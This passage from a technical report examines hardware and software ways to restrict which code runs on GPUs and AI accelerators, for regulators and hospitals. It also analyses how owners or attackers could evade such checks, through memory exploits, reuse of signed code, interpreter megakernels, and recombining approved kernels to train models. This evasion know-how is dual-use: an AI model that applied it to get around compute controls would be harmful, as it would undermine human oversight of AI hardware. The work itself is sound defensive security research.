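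All of this depends on the CPU staying secure against its owner. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers on security flaws in AMD's and Intel's designs, and the vendors fix them with firmware and microcode updates. A verifier can reject a CPU with outdated firmware, but it can't detect a flaw that nobody has reported. NVIDIA's threat model also excludes sophisticated physical attacks. That exclusion may be reasonable for a hospital that worries about a cloud company's staff, but a government that owns the server could spend years attacking it.

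A rule for large training runs would also have to cover several GPUs working together. Hopper lets a virtual machine use eight GPUs but doesn't encrypt the NVLink traffic between them, whereas Blackwell does.

### Validating GPU code with Honeycomb

*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which a measured part of a virtual machine controls what may run on a GPU, so that applications that distrust each other can share it safely. The system analyses a GPU kernel's machine code to show that the kernel can't access memory it shouldn't, rather than checking a signature. It was built with an AMD RX 6900 XT, a consumer graphics card, and AMD server CPUs.

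The design uses privilege levels that SEV-SNP provides inside a virtual machine. A small security monitor runs at the highest level, with the operating system and the application below it. When the application loads a GPU kernel, the monitor validates the machine code and copies it to GPU memory that application kernels can't modify. Only the monitor can write to the command queues, so it also checks every launch. The GPU driver runs in a separate virtual machine, where another monitor stops the driver from mapping one application's private memory into another.

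To validate `vadd`, such a system would work out every address the GPU kernel could write to. Thread *k* writes four bytes at the start address of `sum` plus 4*k*. With 4,096 blocks of 256 threads, *k* is at most 1,048,575, so the writes cover at most 4,194,304 bytes. If the application's own region has at least that much room after the start address, no thread can write outside the region. The validator does this analysis once, at loading. At each launch, the monitor only has to confirm that the actual start address and number of threads satisfy the analysis's assumptions.

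Code such as `a[b[i]]` is harder to analyse because the address depends on a number read from memory, so the developer has to add a bounds check to the GPU kernel. The validator also rejects self-modifying code and any jump to an address computed at runtime. These rules, together with the monitor's control over launches, prevent an application from putting instructions in a data buffer and running them.

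| Measurement | Honeycomb | Ordinary Linux system |
|---|---|---|
| Validating the slowest GPU kernel | About 30 ms | None |
| Validating all 73 GPU kernels in a language-model training program | 162 ms | None |
| Launching an empty GPU kernel | 25.06 µs | 13.15 µs |
| Highest round-trip copying speed | 2.20 GB/s | 10.63 GB/s |
| Trusted code | 82,738 lines | About 1.5 million lines in Linux and its GPU driver, plus AMD's libraries |

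The extra 12 microseconds per launch would significantly slow a GPU kernel as short as `vadd`. It has little effect on large matrix multiplications. Running the language model BERT took 2% longer, and training a small GPT model took no longer. The 23 test applications ranged from 11% faster to 27% slower. Honeycomb can be faster because its driver is simpler than AMD's.

Honeycomb's monitor would be a good place for a signature check because it already receives the final machine code, keeps a protected copy and controls launches. Verifying a signature would add little to the validation time. Porting the validator to NVIDIA GPUs would be difficult because it has to analyze every instruction, and NVIDIA documents little of SASS. A version that only checked signatures could avoid most of this work, but it would have to rely on the signer to reject code that jumps into data.

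The design assumes that the connection between the CPU and GPU can be trusted and that nobody can read or alter the GPU's own memory. The researchers hadn't yet enabled SEV-SNP for the virtual machine that holds the GPU driver. Their results are therefore better evidence of the complete system's overhead than of its security.

### Timing a checksum with SAGE

SAGE is designed for GPUs that have no confidential computing mode. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2023), in *SAGE*, tested it on an A100, an NVIDIA data centre GPU from the Ampere generation. The verifier runs on the host in an SGX enclave, a protected area inside an application on an Intel CPU. It works as follows:

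1. The verifier loads a special program onto the GPU and sends it a set of random challenges.
2. The program computes a checksum of its own code, starting from the challenges. It keeps all the SMs busy so that no other program can run without slowing it down.
3. The verifier computes the same checksum and measures how long the GPU takes to answer. An altered program should give a wrong answer or a late one.
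4. If the answer is correct and on time, the two sides agree on a secret key. The GPU program then accepts only commands that carry a valid tag made with this key, and it launches the user's GPU kernel itself.

An earlier version of the paper, *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), adds a direct check of the user's code *M*. The verifier sends a random number *r*, and the GPU program returns H(*r* ‖ *M*). An enclave that already had a signed copy of *M* could verify the signature, compute the hash itself and compare it with the one the GPU returned.

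The timing test has to be very precise. The unmodified checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the researchers set the limit at 0.4964 seconds. When they added one no-op instruction to the program's 428, the shortest run took 0.4966 seconds, so the verifier would have caught the change by 0.2 milliseconds. With this limit, about one in 200 attempts with the unmodified checksum also fails and has to start again.

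That test left out a defence that SAGE needs. An attacker could run an altered program while computing the checksum over an intact copy elsewhere in memory. To prevent this, the checksum program should modify its own instructions as it runs, but this reduced its use of the GPU to 75% of the maximum. The idle time might let an attacker add instructions without causing a delay. Another version restored full use of the GPU, but the verifier then needed 497 seconds on an AMD CPU or 2,337 seconds on an Intel one to compute the expected answer. No tested version had this defence, full use of the GPU and a practical verification time.

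Once SAGE is running, it adds less than 5% to the running time of GPU kernels that take longer than about 14 milliseconds. *ShadowScope* (2025) criticises a group of defences, including SAGE, for high overhead and for covering only some attacks. For long GPU kernels, the limited coverage seems the more serious problem.

SAGE assumes that the verifier knows the GPU's exact model, core count and clock speed, and that attackers can change only software. An owner could install a faster GPU or raise the clock speed, then use the time saved to run altered code. SAGE also relies on CUDA to keep other software out of the memory that its GPU program allocates. An owner who rebuilds the kernel-mode driver might be able to reach that memory without using CUDA.

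Ivanov and colleagues suggest using SAGE alongside confidential computing mode, so that one can still protect the code if the other fails. The combination could help a hospital that controls its own hardware and worries about a flaw in NVIDIA's protections. It would give a regulator little extra assurance, because the owner could still change the hardware the timing test depends on.

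## Checking signatures in GPU hardware

A signature check in the GPU's circuits would still apply if the owner moved the GPU to another server or ran a different driver. The owner would have to alter the chip to remove the check.

A small trusted program on the GPU, the loader, could verify each GPU kernel's signature once, at loading. The hardware would then only compare what is about to run with the loader's result. NVIDIA could put this comparison in three places:

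| Position | What it compares | How often | What the chip must store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command processor, which reads the QMD | The code address with a list of approved GPU kernels | Once per launch | The list, where the host can't change it |
| Memory-management unit (MMU), which translates virtual addresses | The kind of access with an execute permission | At each translation | A permission bit for each page |
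| Instruction fetch in the SM | The instructions with an authentication tag | Each time the instruction cache takes in new code | A secret key, and a tag for each piece of code |

### The command processor

The command processor could do the launch-time lookup instead of the driver or the GSP, using the loader's list of approved physical addresses. At 16 bytes per entry, a list of 10,000 GPU kernels occupies 160 kilobytes, and a lookup should take well under a microsecond.

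This check covers only the address where a GPU kernel starts. A kernel that starts at an approved address can still jump to instructions in a data buffer, and the owner can change the page tables just after the lookup. NVIDIA would also have to apply the same check to kernels that the GPU launches itself.

The closest research design is Graviton, which protects a cloud customer's work from the host. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) credits it with starting the work on trusted execution on GPUs. In the design Volos, Vaswani and Bruno (2018) describe, the host driver still decides where everything goes in GPU memory, but it can no longer write the page tables and must ask the command processor to make each change.

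The command processor keeps an ownership table with an 8-byte record for every 4-kilobyte page. It blocks attempts to map one customer's page for another, and it unmaps a page only when given a tag made with the owner's key. The table sits in hidden memory that neither the host nor GPU kernels can reach. It takes 12 megabytes on a card with 6 gigabytes of memory, so an H100 with 80 gigabytes would need about 160 megabytes.

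Graviton can also measure code with a new command, `CH_MEASURE`, which returns a keyed hash of a range of pages. The customer's software on the CPU first copies a small decryption kernel to the GPU, measures it and compares the result with its own hash. That kernel then decrypts and authenticates the rest of the customer's code and data.

The customer's software makes the comparison, so a customer can approve anything. To enforce a regulator's approval instead, the command processor would have to check the regulator's signature itself and record the result in the ownership table. Graviton also leaves the SMs unchanged, so they could still execute instructions from the customer's data pages.

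The command processors of the time weren't programmable, so Volos and colleagues emulated the new commands on a GTX Titan Black, an older NVIDIA card. They translated each new command into existing ones that interrupted the CPU, where modified driver software carried it out. The overhead was 17% for training an image classifier, 26% for an option-pricing program and 33% for training a second neural network. For the 17% figure, the researchers assumed that the GPU decrypts commands in hardware, which they simulated with a short delay. Without that assumption, training the classifier took 53% longer.

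A signature check alone should add much less overhead than Graviton does, because most of Graviton's overhead comes from encryption. Copying 64 megabytes securely took 177 milliseconds instead of 11. The ownership checks were faster, but their duration depended heavily on page size. They took 14 microseconds when the driver mapped eight 4-kilobyte pages and 297 microseconds for eight 128-kilobyte pages, because the table has 32 records for each large page. The checks would be faster on real hardware, because the emulator had to access the table from the CPU.

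### An execute permission in the page tables

CPUs can mark a page of memory as non-executable and refuse to run instructions from it. NVIDIA documents no such permission for its GPUs.

NVIDIA's *Pascal MMU Format Changes*, a manual for its 2016 GPU generation, lists three restrictions that a page-table entry can impose: making a page read-only, reserving it for privileged requests, and forbidding atomic operations, which read and change a value in one step. Fernandes lists the same three for a later format, the one before Hopper's.

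For Hopper, the best evidence is an NVIDIA header file that an NVIDIA engineer added to Linux. In the version Skeggs (2025) published in *drm/nouveau*, five bits of each page table entry hold the page's permissions and related settings. The header defines all 32 possible values as combinations of five choices, none of which concerns execution: the three older restrictions, whether the GPU caches the page, and whether it counts accesses to the page.

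Blackwell seems to be the same. Skeggs writes that Blackwell reuses most of the code added for Hopper, and Fernandes labels the format as being for Hopper and later GPUs. (Fernandes's patch has the same five settings but swaps the positions of two, so a designer should work from NVIDIA's header.)

The fault codes also suggest that the GPU has no execute permission. NVIDIA's open memory driver distinguishes faults caused by prefetches, reads, writes and two kinds of atomic operation, but not by instruction fetches. An undocumented permission is still possible, although WarpGuard states that there is none.

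Other GPUs have an execute bit for memory pages. The Linux kernel documentation's *GPU Debugging* lists a page-fault code on AMD GPUs for a page without this bit set. NtDoc's *DXGK_PTE*, a reprint of Microsoft's driver reference, lists a `NoExecute` flag in Windows's general GPU page-table entry and leaves the exact format to the hardware.

NVIDIA has room to add the permission, because the header assigns no meaning to bits 52 to 60 of Hopper's 64-bit entry. The MMU would also need to know which requests are instruction fetches. The delay should be negligible, because the permission would arrive with the translation, as the read-only setting does today. Volos and colleagues warn that more elaborate checks like those in Intel's SGX would leave GPUs badly underused, because GPUs are so sensitive to translation delays.

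But an execute bit alone wouldn't restrict the owner, because the host writes the page tables and could mark any page as executable. It would mainly protect the hospital from an attacker who has taken over an application but not the driver. A regulator would need either a trusted processor that controls the page tables, as in Graviton, or a permission that belongs to the physical memory and the page tables can't override.

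### Instruction fetch in the SM

The SM could instead check the instructions themselves. After verifying `vadd`, the loader would compute a tag for each short piece of its code:

*t* = MAC(*k*, *a* ‖ *c*)

Here *c* is the piece of code, *a* is its physical address, and *k* is a secret key that the GPU generates at each start. The SM recomputes the tag when it loads the code into its instruction cache, and stops if the result differs from the original tag. Including the address prevents an attacker from rearranging approved code.

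Checking code as it enters the cache requires far fewer checks than checking each instruction as it runs. Suppose the cache takes in 128 bytes at a time. `vadd` is 512 bytes long, so each of the RTX 4090's 128 SMs would check four pieces, for a total of 512 checks if every cache started empty. Checking each instruction as it runs would take up to about a million checks, because the launch has 32,768 warps that each run up to 32 instructions. Storing an 8-byte tag for each 128-byte piece would make the code take up about 6% more memory.

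The tags would detect changes that page permissions miss, such as direct tampering with the memory chips. An attacker could still restore old code along with its old tag, so the GPU would need a new key or version number each time it reused an address.

For data centre GPUs, this extra protection may not be worth the added circuitry and delay. Volos and colleagues trust the GPU's memory where it sits in the same package as the processor, because the connections between them are extremely hard to reach. Tags would be more useful on cards such as the RTX 4090 and the Titan Black that they tested, which have separate memory chips on the circuit board. Every SM would need a circuit to compute the tags, which would add delay in the part of the chip where designers least want it.

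### Verifying once and refusing other fetches

The most practical design checks the signature when code is loaded, prevents changes to the memory that holds approved code, and has the hardware block instruction fetches from anywhere else. It needs a map of physical memory with one bit for each 2-megabyte block. For 80 gigabytes of memory, the map takes 40,960 bits, or 5 kilobytes, which would easily fit on the chip.

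For `vadd`, it would work as follows:

1. The GPU starts with every bit in the map set to "not executable". Only the loader can change them.
2. libcuda submits the cubin and its signature. The loader copies both to memory that the host can't write to and verifies the signature.
3. The loader places the machine code at physical address *A*, fills in any addresses the code needs, and stops all other writes to that block.
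4. The loader marks the block as executable. The host driver maps the virtual address *V* to *A* in the page tables, as it does now.
5. libcuda writes *V* into the QMD and rings the doorbell. Neither the loader nor the GSP takes part in the launch.
6. When an SM fetches the first instruction, the MMU translates *V* into *A* and checks the map. It keeps the answer with the translation, so later fetches from the same page need no new lookup.

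The host can keep control of the page tables, because the check comes after translation. The owner's options then look like this:

| What the owner tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Puts the address of a data buffer in the QMD | The MMU refuses the fetch |
| Changes the page tables so that *V* leads to the buffer | The MMU refuses the fetch |
| Writes new code over `vadd` | The hardware blocks the write |
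| Maps *V* to memory in the host or another GPU | The MMU refuses, because the map covers only local memory |
| Maps *V* to a different approved GPU kernel | That kernel runs |
| Starts `vadd` in the middle | It runs, unless the command processor also checks starting addresses |

Step 3 has to cover everything that can write to GPU memory, including the SMs, the copy engines, the host's direct window and other GPUs connected by NVLink. A read-only setting in the page tables isn't enough, because the host could create a second, writable mapping of the same block. The fourth row matters because Hopper's page-table entries can point to host memory or to another GPU's memory. NVIDIA doesn't document whether SMs can fetch instructions from there, so a designer should assume they can.

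To remove code, the loader must clear the executable bit, wait for running GPU kernels to finish with the block, and empty the instruction caches and cached address translations before it allows writes to the block again. Graviton's command processor likewise clears old translations itself instead of relying on the driver.

The map would add almost no delay to a launch, and loading would take about as long as with a check in the GSP. Small GPU kernels can share a block, so the 512-byte `vadd` wouldn't need 2 megabytes to itself. Getting code approved would be a larger burden, because graphics programs and any GPU kernels that NVIDIA's driver uses for its own work also run on the SMs and would need signatures. Debuggers that insert instructions would stop working unless the loader approved the changed code.

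### Graphcore's IPU

Vaswani, Volos and colleagues added related security hardware to an AI chip, the Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU) from the British company Graphcore, and described it in *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (2023). Two of Graviton's three designers worked on the project. The extensions were experimental, but they are in the manufactured silicon of the GC200 model, so the paper's performance figures don't depend on emulation.

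Suppose two hospitals want to train a model together without showing each other their patient data. They would proceed roughly as follows:

1. They compile the training program in advance into a self-contained binary.
2. A separate security chip on the IPU's circuit board, the Confidential Compute Unit, sets up a protected session on the IPU. It signs a report that describes the IPU and the program.
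3. Each hospital checks the report. If it accepts the program, it releases the key to its data.
4. The IPU decrypts the code and data inside the chip and runs the program. The host can no longer change the program or the IPU's settings.

The key holders decide whether to admit a program, so this scheme doesn't restrict someone who owns both the IPU and the data. To enforce a regulator's rule, the security chip would have to refuse to start any program that lacks the regulator's signature. That looks like a modest change, because the chip already measures and launches every protected program. The regulator would also have to stop the owner from using the IPU in its ordinary, unprotected mode.

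A signature on an IPU program would cover much more than a signature on a GPU kernel. The IPU's compiler decides in advance which core does what, where everything goes in memory and when data moves, so the binary defines the program's entire data and control flow, as Vaswani and colleagues explain. On a GPU, the host chooses which kernels to launch, in what order and with what arguments, and approving each kernel separately does not restrict those choices.

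The job is also easier on an IPU because the program runs from memory on the chip. Each GC200 has 1,472 cores and about 900 megabytes of this memory. A protected program has exclusive use of the IPU until it ends, so no other program can interfere with it.

GPU programs could move partway towards this. A signed CUDA graph would fix a sequence of launches if the hardware prevented later changes. But `torch.compile` may generate new code when the shape of the data changes, which is impossible with a static binary.

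The extensions take up less than 1% of the IPU, slow training by less than 5%, and require no changes to the cores or the memory system. The prototype has two physical weaknesses. The security chip is separate from the IPU, so someone with access to the board could attack the link between them, and the links between IPUs aren't encrypted. Vaswani and colleagues say a later generation could fix both.

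### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

If a GPU has only one circuit that checks signatures, someone with the right laboratory equipment might disable it and then use the GPU freely. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip instead. Each block controls a minor but essential function, such as an adder or a switch that routes data, and stops that function when the block's usage allowance runs out.

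As with the licences that the GSP could enforce, the block generates a 128-bit random number and an authority signs a licence for it. But each block verifies its own licence with a public key built into its circuits, and its allowance is measured in operations instead of hours. Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly to verify signatures. Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

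To defeat the system, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. Petrie notes that the most common tools for editing circuits are too coarse for the newest chips, and suggests placing the security circuits beside the ones they control. This should work well against a company trying to unlock GPUs in secret. Petrie treats stopping a government with its own chip experts as a more ambitious goal. Nobody has built the proposed design into a chip yet, so how well the blocks resist attack is untested.

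The blocks don't identify code. A block that controls an adder receives two numbers but no information about whether `vadd` or an unapproved GPU kernel supplied them. Petrie mentions licences for approved workloads as future work but doesn't give a design.

The authority could start by putting the hash of an approved list *L* in each licence. For a block's random number *r*, the licence would be:

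*s* = Sign(*sk*, *r* ‖ H(*L*))

The blocks then need a way to determine whether the running code is on the list. The loader could send them an identifier for the list it enforces, and they would stop working if that list didn't match the licence. This would be cheap to build, and the regulator could withdraw approval of a GPU kernel by issuing new licences only for a newer list. But all the blocks would then depend on one loader. An attacker who controlled it could make it report the right list while loading any code, so the design would lose the main advantage of having thousands of blocks.

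Alternatively, some blocks could check code themselves at each SM's instruction cache. An attacker would have to defeat more than a hundred separate checkers on a large GPU. Each checker would need a circuit to compute hashes or tags and access to the approved list, which would make it considerably larger than Petrie's block. The simpler blocks elsewhere on the chip could still enforce the licence. This combination would be the hardest to bypass, but it would require the most changes to the SM.

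Ten thousand blocks produce 160 kilobytes of random numbers for each round of licences. Petrie's estimate of about 10 kilobytes corresponds to roughly 600 blocks. Even 160 kilobytes is little data, but the operators of a data centre with no internet connection might object to sending out numbers that they can't inspect for hidden information. If the authority lost all its signing keys, every chip would eventually stop.

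### What only a new generation could add

A firmware update can give the GSP new rules, but it can't connect two circuits. For example, the driver could already set an unused bit in Hopper's page-table entries, but nothing published suggests that this would change what the MMU does. A firmware update also can't add security blocks beside the adders in existing GPUs.

NVIDIA may be able to reuse some parts. Its GPUs already verify firmware and keep the host out of certain memory regions. To complete the design with the memory map, a new generation would need at least:

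- a signal that tells the MMU when an SM is fetching an instruction
- the executable map, with a check after every new translation
- a block on writes to approved code, whatever the source of the write
- a processor for the loader, isolated from GSP-RM and fast enough to hash large libraries
- the approver's public key in a form that the owner can't replace
- protection against older loader firmware, and no setting that turns the check off

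AMD may have less to add, because its GPUs already have an execute permission. AMD would still have to stop the owner from setting it.

A hardware check would take a long time to become widespread. Petrie points out that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and that new AI chips then need more time to displace older ones. Mai and colleagues gave the same delay as a reason for building Honeycomb in software. An owner could avoid the check by running unapproved code on older GPUs until they wore out or became too slow to be useful.

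## What approved code can still do after the check

If NVIDIA builds the hardware check, the SMs will run only code whose signature a trusted loader has verified. The owner will still choose which GPU kernels to launch, in what order, and what data they read. A bug in a signed kernel may also let an attacker redirect its execution. On today's GPUs, which lack the hardware check, an attacker may even rewrite the code.

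### Code that changes after loading

A memory error is a bug that lets a program read or write outside the buffer it is supposed to use. Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, studied what an attacker could do with such a bug in a GPU program. They tested cards from the Volta, Turing, Ampere and Ada generations, with drivers released between July 2021 and March 2024. On all of them, an attacker could overwrite loaded code or make the SMs execute instructions from a data buffer. They don't list Hopper or Blackwell among the tested generations.

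To show the consequences, the researchers added a memory error to an image-recognition service and used it to change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. In the worst cases, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. They didn't find an exploitable error in a real machine-learning framework, so the experiment shows how much damage one bug could do, but not how common such bugs are. They do cite a survey of 175 GPU programs that found 13 buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, in seven of them.

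NVIDIA could fix half of this problem with a driver update that makes code pages read-only. Guo and colleagues found that the driver left the page tables' read-only setting off even for these pages, and that the GPU blocked writes to a page when they turned the setting on. This would protect the hospital from bugs in its own programs, but an owner who controls the driver could turn the setting off. To fix the other half and stop the SMs from executing data, NVIDIA would have to add an execute permission.

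An attacker who can corrupt the page tables can bypass page permissions. Infosecurity Magazine's *GPU Rowhammer Attack Enables Privilege Escalation and Full System Compromise* describes GPUBreach, an attack from the University of Toronto that corrupts page tables by flipping bits in GDDR6, a type of memory used on many graphics cards. An ordinary GPU kernel could then read and write any GPU memory. Such bit flips should not affect a permission map stored on the chip. The approved code would still be in GDDR6, though, so only a check at instruction fetch would reliably catch a flipped bit there.

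### Redirecting code that nobody has changed

An attacker can misuse a program without changing its code. When a program calls a function, it may store the return address in memory. If an attacker overwrites that address, the function returns somewhere else, possibly to the middle of another approved function.

*CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda* (Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert, 2025) assumes a GPU that already blocks both changes to code and execution of data. NVIDIA's runtime library puts some of its own code on the GPU with every CUDA program. The paper shows, on a Quadro T400 (a Turing card), that an attacker could combine fragments of this code to perform any computation, using only instructions from code with a valid signature.

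A regulator has to assume that the owner would exploit such a bug, since the owner controls the inputs to every approved kernel. Exploiting the bug would be a poor way to train a large model, because most of the fragments do very little, such as loading a few registers. The hospital is at greater risk, because an attacker could do serious harm by putting just a few wrong values in a diagnosis.

The usual defence is control-flow integrity, which checks the destination of a jump or return before the program goes there. Igor Santos-Grueiro's *WarpGuard* (2026) applies it to SASS. It is a separate work from the WarpGuard by Lindenmeier and colleagues, which attests execution across the CPU and GPU. Santos-Grueiro's system works as follows:

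1. When an application loads a GPU kernel, the system disassembles the machine code and finds every return and every jump or call whose destination can vary.
2. For each of these jumps and calls, it tries to work out a list of legitimate destinations. If it can't, it marks the instruction as unsupported instead of allowing every destination.
3. When a function is called, the system records the correct return address with a tag made from a secret key. An attacker who overwrites both the address and the record still can't produce a valid tag.
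4. Just before each protected jump or return, it checks the destination and stops the GPU kernel if the check fails.

Santos-Grueiro analysed 77 GPU binaries containing 51,621 control-flow instructions. Most had fixed destinations, but 1,343 were returns and 160 were jumps or calls with variable destinations. In the attack tests that reached a protected instruction with a forbidden destination, the system stopped the GPU kernel in time. It can't prevent an attacker from swapping one legitimate destination for another, and its lists of allowed destinations left 94 such alternatives open.

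The main prototype made programs take about nine to ten times as long. Most of this delay came from NVBit, a tool that inserts instructions into GPU code at runtime, and little came from the checks themselves. A second version avoids NVBit by patching the machine code before it loads, but it supports only Ada GPUs and reviewed code patterns. It found instructions it could protect in only 17 of 59 real cubins. The main tests used an RTX 4070 laptop GPU, with smaller tests on Turing, Ampere and Hopper cards.

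This WarpGuard trusts the host and doesn't check whether someone has changed the code, so it would complement a signature check. It also trusts the host with its secret key, which an owner could extract. If a compiler instead added the checks before the approver signed the code, the owner couldn't remove them without invalidating the signature. But the GPU would need somewhere to hide the key from the owner and the running kernel, and Santos-Grueiro notes that current GPUs offer no hardware-protected secret for this.

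Catching the memory error first may add less overhead. *CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tool for detecting memory corruption on NVIDIA GPUs slowed 44 programs by an average of 13%. The programs included language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A hospital could probably accept that slowdown for its most sensitive work.

### Signed code that takes instructions from data

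An interpreter is a program that reads instructions from data and carries them out. If a GPU kernel is an interpreter, its signature covers which instructions it can carry out, but not the list of instructions it receives as data.

Interpreters are becoming more common on GPUs because they can make language models faster. A model generates text one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and each token requires a full pass through the model. *Look Ma, No Bubbles!* (Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, 2025) found that popular software splits each pass through Llama-1B, a small model, into about a hundred kernels, and the GPU wastes time between them. The paper replaces these kernels with one "megakernel", in which each SM reads a list of tasks and executes them in turn. Python code on the host writes the lists, using seven types of task.

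*We Bought the Whole GPU* (Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, 2025) later adapted the design to the much larger Llama-70B, with nine types of task. An earlier project, *ThunderMLA* (Spector, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), says that the instructions passed at runtime can "dramatically modify its behavior".

The language model developer Cohere has built a complete server around a megakernel. Cohere's *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026) describes each task as a record of 32 integers. The first integer selects one of 16 operations, and the others specify details such as the layer and the part of the matrix to compute. On an H100, the megakernel generates text for a single user 1.58 times as fast as vLLM. Operators who want that speed will ask approvers to sign kernels like this one.

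A much smaller interpreter is enough to show the problem:

```
__global__ void run(const int *task, float *m)
{
    for (; task[0] != 0; task += 4) {
        float a = m[task[1]], b = m[task[2]];
        m[task[3]] = (task[0] == 1) ? a + b : a * b;
    }
}
```

Each task has four integers: an operation, the positions of two inputs and the position of the result. Operation 1 adds, 2 multiplies and 0 ends the list. Suppose that the approver signs the cubin for `run` and the host launches it with one thread. The host sets `m[0]` to 3 and `m[1]` to 4, then supplies one of two lists:

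| Task list | What `run` does | Final value of `m[2]` |
|---|---|---|
| `2 0 0 2`, `2 1 1 3`, `1 2 3 2`, `0` | Squares both numbers, then adds the squares | 9 + 16 = 25 |
| `1 0 1 2`, `2 2 2 2`, `0` | Adds the numbers, then squares the sum | 7 × 7 = 49 |

The cubin, its hash and its signature are the same in both cases. Cohere's kernel is less flexible than `run` because its operations suit one type of model. But many of those operations are matrix multiplications, and the task list determines which operations run and on what data.

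### Signing the task list

An approver could treat the task list as code and sign it too. The trusted loader would put the signed list in memory that the host can't change, and the interpreter would have to reject lists from anywhere else. This looks feasible for much of Cohere's server, which prepares its lists in advance for each batch size (at most eight requests) and range of text lengths.

Some tasks are missing from these lists because they depend on the data. The amount of attention work varies with the length of each user's text. North Mini Code also has 128 "experts", which are specialised parts of the model. A router chooses eight for each token, and only then does the GPU create the expert tasks. An approver would therefore have to sign the rules for creating tasks as well as the fixed lists.

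Newer compilers make megakernels easier to produce and their behavior more dependent on data. *MPK* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) converts a PyTorch model into a megakernel after the developer changes a few lines of code. Some of the SMs then assign tasks to the rest. *Event Tensor* (Jin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) adds support for tasks whose size or order depends on the data.

A program could check a task list for at least some properties. *AutoMegaKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) describes a validator that rejects lists that could make the GPU wait forever or read a result before it is ready. It rejected all 6,091 unsafe test lists and accepted all 360 lists that the compiler had produced for real use. A regulator would have to move such a validator into the trusted loader, because the owner can skip one that runs on the host. The validator also doesn't check what the computation is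 for, so it would accept a well-formed list for a forbidden model.

### Approved kernels in an unapproved order

Without a megakernel, one step of running a model can take hundreds or thousands of kernel launches, according to Cheng and colleagues. Signing the kernels individually doesn't restrict how the host combines them.

Matrix multiplication is the most important example. Numerical libraries usually provide it in a general form:

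*C* ← *αAB* + *βC*

*A*, *B* and *C* are matrices, and the host chooses the numbers *α* and *β*. Suppose a regulator signs this kernel so that the hospital can use an existing model but not train one. Take a model with a single weight *W* = 3. It multiplies its input *X* = 2 by this weight, and the correct answer is 10. The same signed kernel can both use the model and train it:

| Purpose | *A* | *B* | *C* before | *α* | *β* | *C* after |
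|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model | Input, 2 | Weight, 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Prediction, 6 |
| Training: find the error | Input, 2 | Weight, 3 | Correct answer, 10 | 1 | −1 | Error, −4 |
| Training: adjust the weight | Input, 2 | Error, −4 | Weight, 3 | −0.1 | 1 | New weight, 3.8 |

With the new weight, the model predicts 7.6 instead of 6, which is closer to 10. Repeating the last two rows brings the prediction closer still. A real model has large matrices and other operations between its layers, but most of the arithmetic in training is also matrix multiplication.

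The regulator could refuse to sign kernels that are useful only for training, such as those that compute gradients for attention. The hospital could still rebuild those operations from approved multiplications and additions. They would probably run more slowly, but the refusal would not completely prevent training.

### Attesting what the CPU and GPU did together

WarpGuard, by Lindenmeier and colleagues, addresses part of this problem with its policy for each launch instruction. It also records the path each kernel takes through its code. Threads in a warp usually follow the same path, so one thread writes the records for all 32. A separate verifier compares these records with a map of the permitted paths.

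The researchers tested WarpGuard on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small robotics computer with an Ampere GPU. They reproduced a published attack that redirects a running GPU kernel, and the verifier detected the forbidden return. They argue from its design that WarpGuard would also detect a swapped kernel or a changed number of threads, but they didn't test those attacks.

The slowdown depends on how much detail WarpGuard records. It can log every block of instructions that runs without a branch, or only the start of each function:

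| Test programs | Slowdown when logging every block | Slowdown when logging only functions |
|---|---|---|
| Eight AI models for tasks such as recognising images | 15.5 to 120 times | 1.9 to 6.9 times |
| SPECaccel, a set of scientific programs | 39.3 times on average | 26.7 times on average |

Most of the slowdown comes from the tools that insert the logging code, as in Santos-Grueiro's system. Hardware that recorded the execution path could reduce the slowdown, but NVIDIA offers no such feature publicly. Programs with a few long-running kernels slow down much less than those with many short ones.

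The prototype is also incomplete because it doesn't verify the records it collects of the CPU's path, and a person has to compare the launches with the policy. A hijacked kernel might alter the GPU's records before the host reads them. The design relies on the operating system, GPU driver and CUDA being trustworthy, so a regulator could use it against an owner only if all three ran in an attested virtual machine.

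Even a complete version might not distinguish the three rows in the matrix multiplication table. All three launches could come from the same instruction in a library, with the same kernel and the same number of threads. Only the arguments differ, and the policy doesn't cover those.

A signed CUDA graph would restrict the hospital more, because it fixes both the order of operations and their arguments. Cheng and colleagues describe these graphs as largely static, so the approver would have to sign a new version whenever the operations, their order or the shape of the data changed.

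A graph with only one multiplication still gives the owner a lot of freedom. Suppose it allows only the first row of the table, with *α* = 1 and *β* = 0. The hospital can put the error, −4, where the weight should be, and the GPU returns 2 × −4 = −8. The CPU then computes the new weight as 3 − 0.1 × −8 = 3.8. A graph for a whole language model would be much harder to misuse in this way, because the owner couldn't easily separate one multiplication from the operations around it.

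### What a stronger checkpoint can close

| Gap | What a stronger checkpoint can do | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the code or adds new code | Block writes to approved code and refuse to execute anything else | Protection against physical tampering and memory faults |
| Someone redirects approved code | Require control-flow checks in all signed code | Fewer memory errors, and tighter lists of destinations |
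| A signed kernel interprets data | Verify task lists as if they were code | Rules for tasks that the GPU creates while it runs |
| The host combines approved kernels freely | Accept only signed launch sequences | Rules on data or on total computation |

A checkpoint for code can largely close the first gap, but not the others, without information about the program's purpose. For the last two, the approver has to decide which computations are acceptable, and someone has to write that decision as a machine-checkable rule.

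Rules on data can help the hospital, which could sign its model's weights, keep them in read-only memory and detect any tampering. The regulator would have more trouble enforcing such rules, because the GPU can't distinguish weights from other numbers. The owner could put unapproved weights in an ordinary buffer and pass them to an approved kernel as input.

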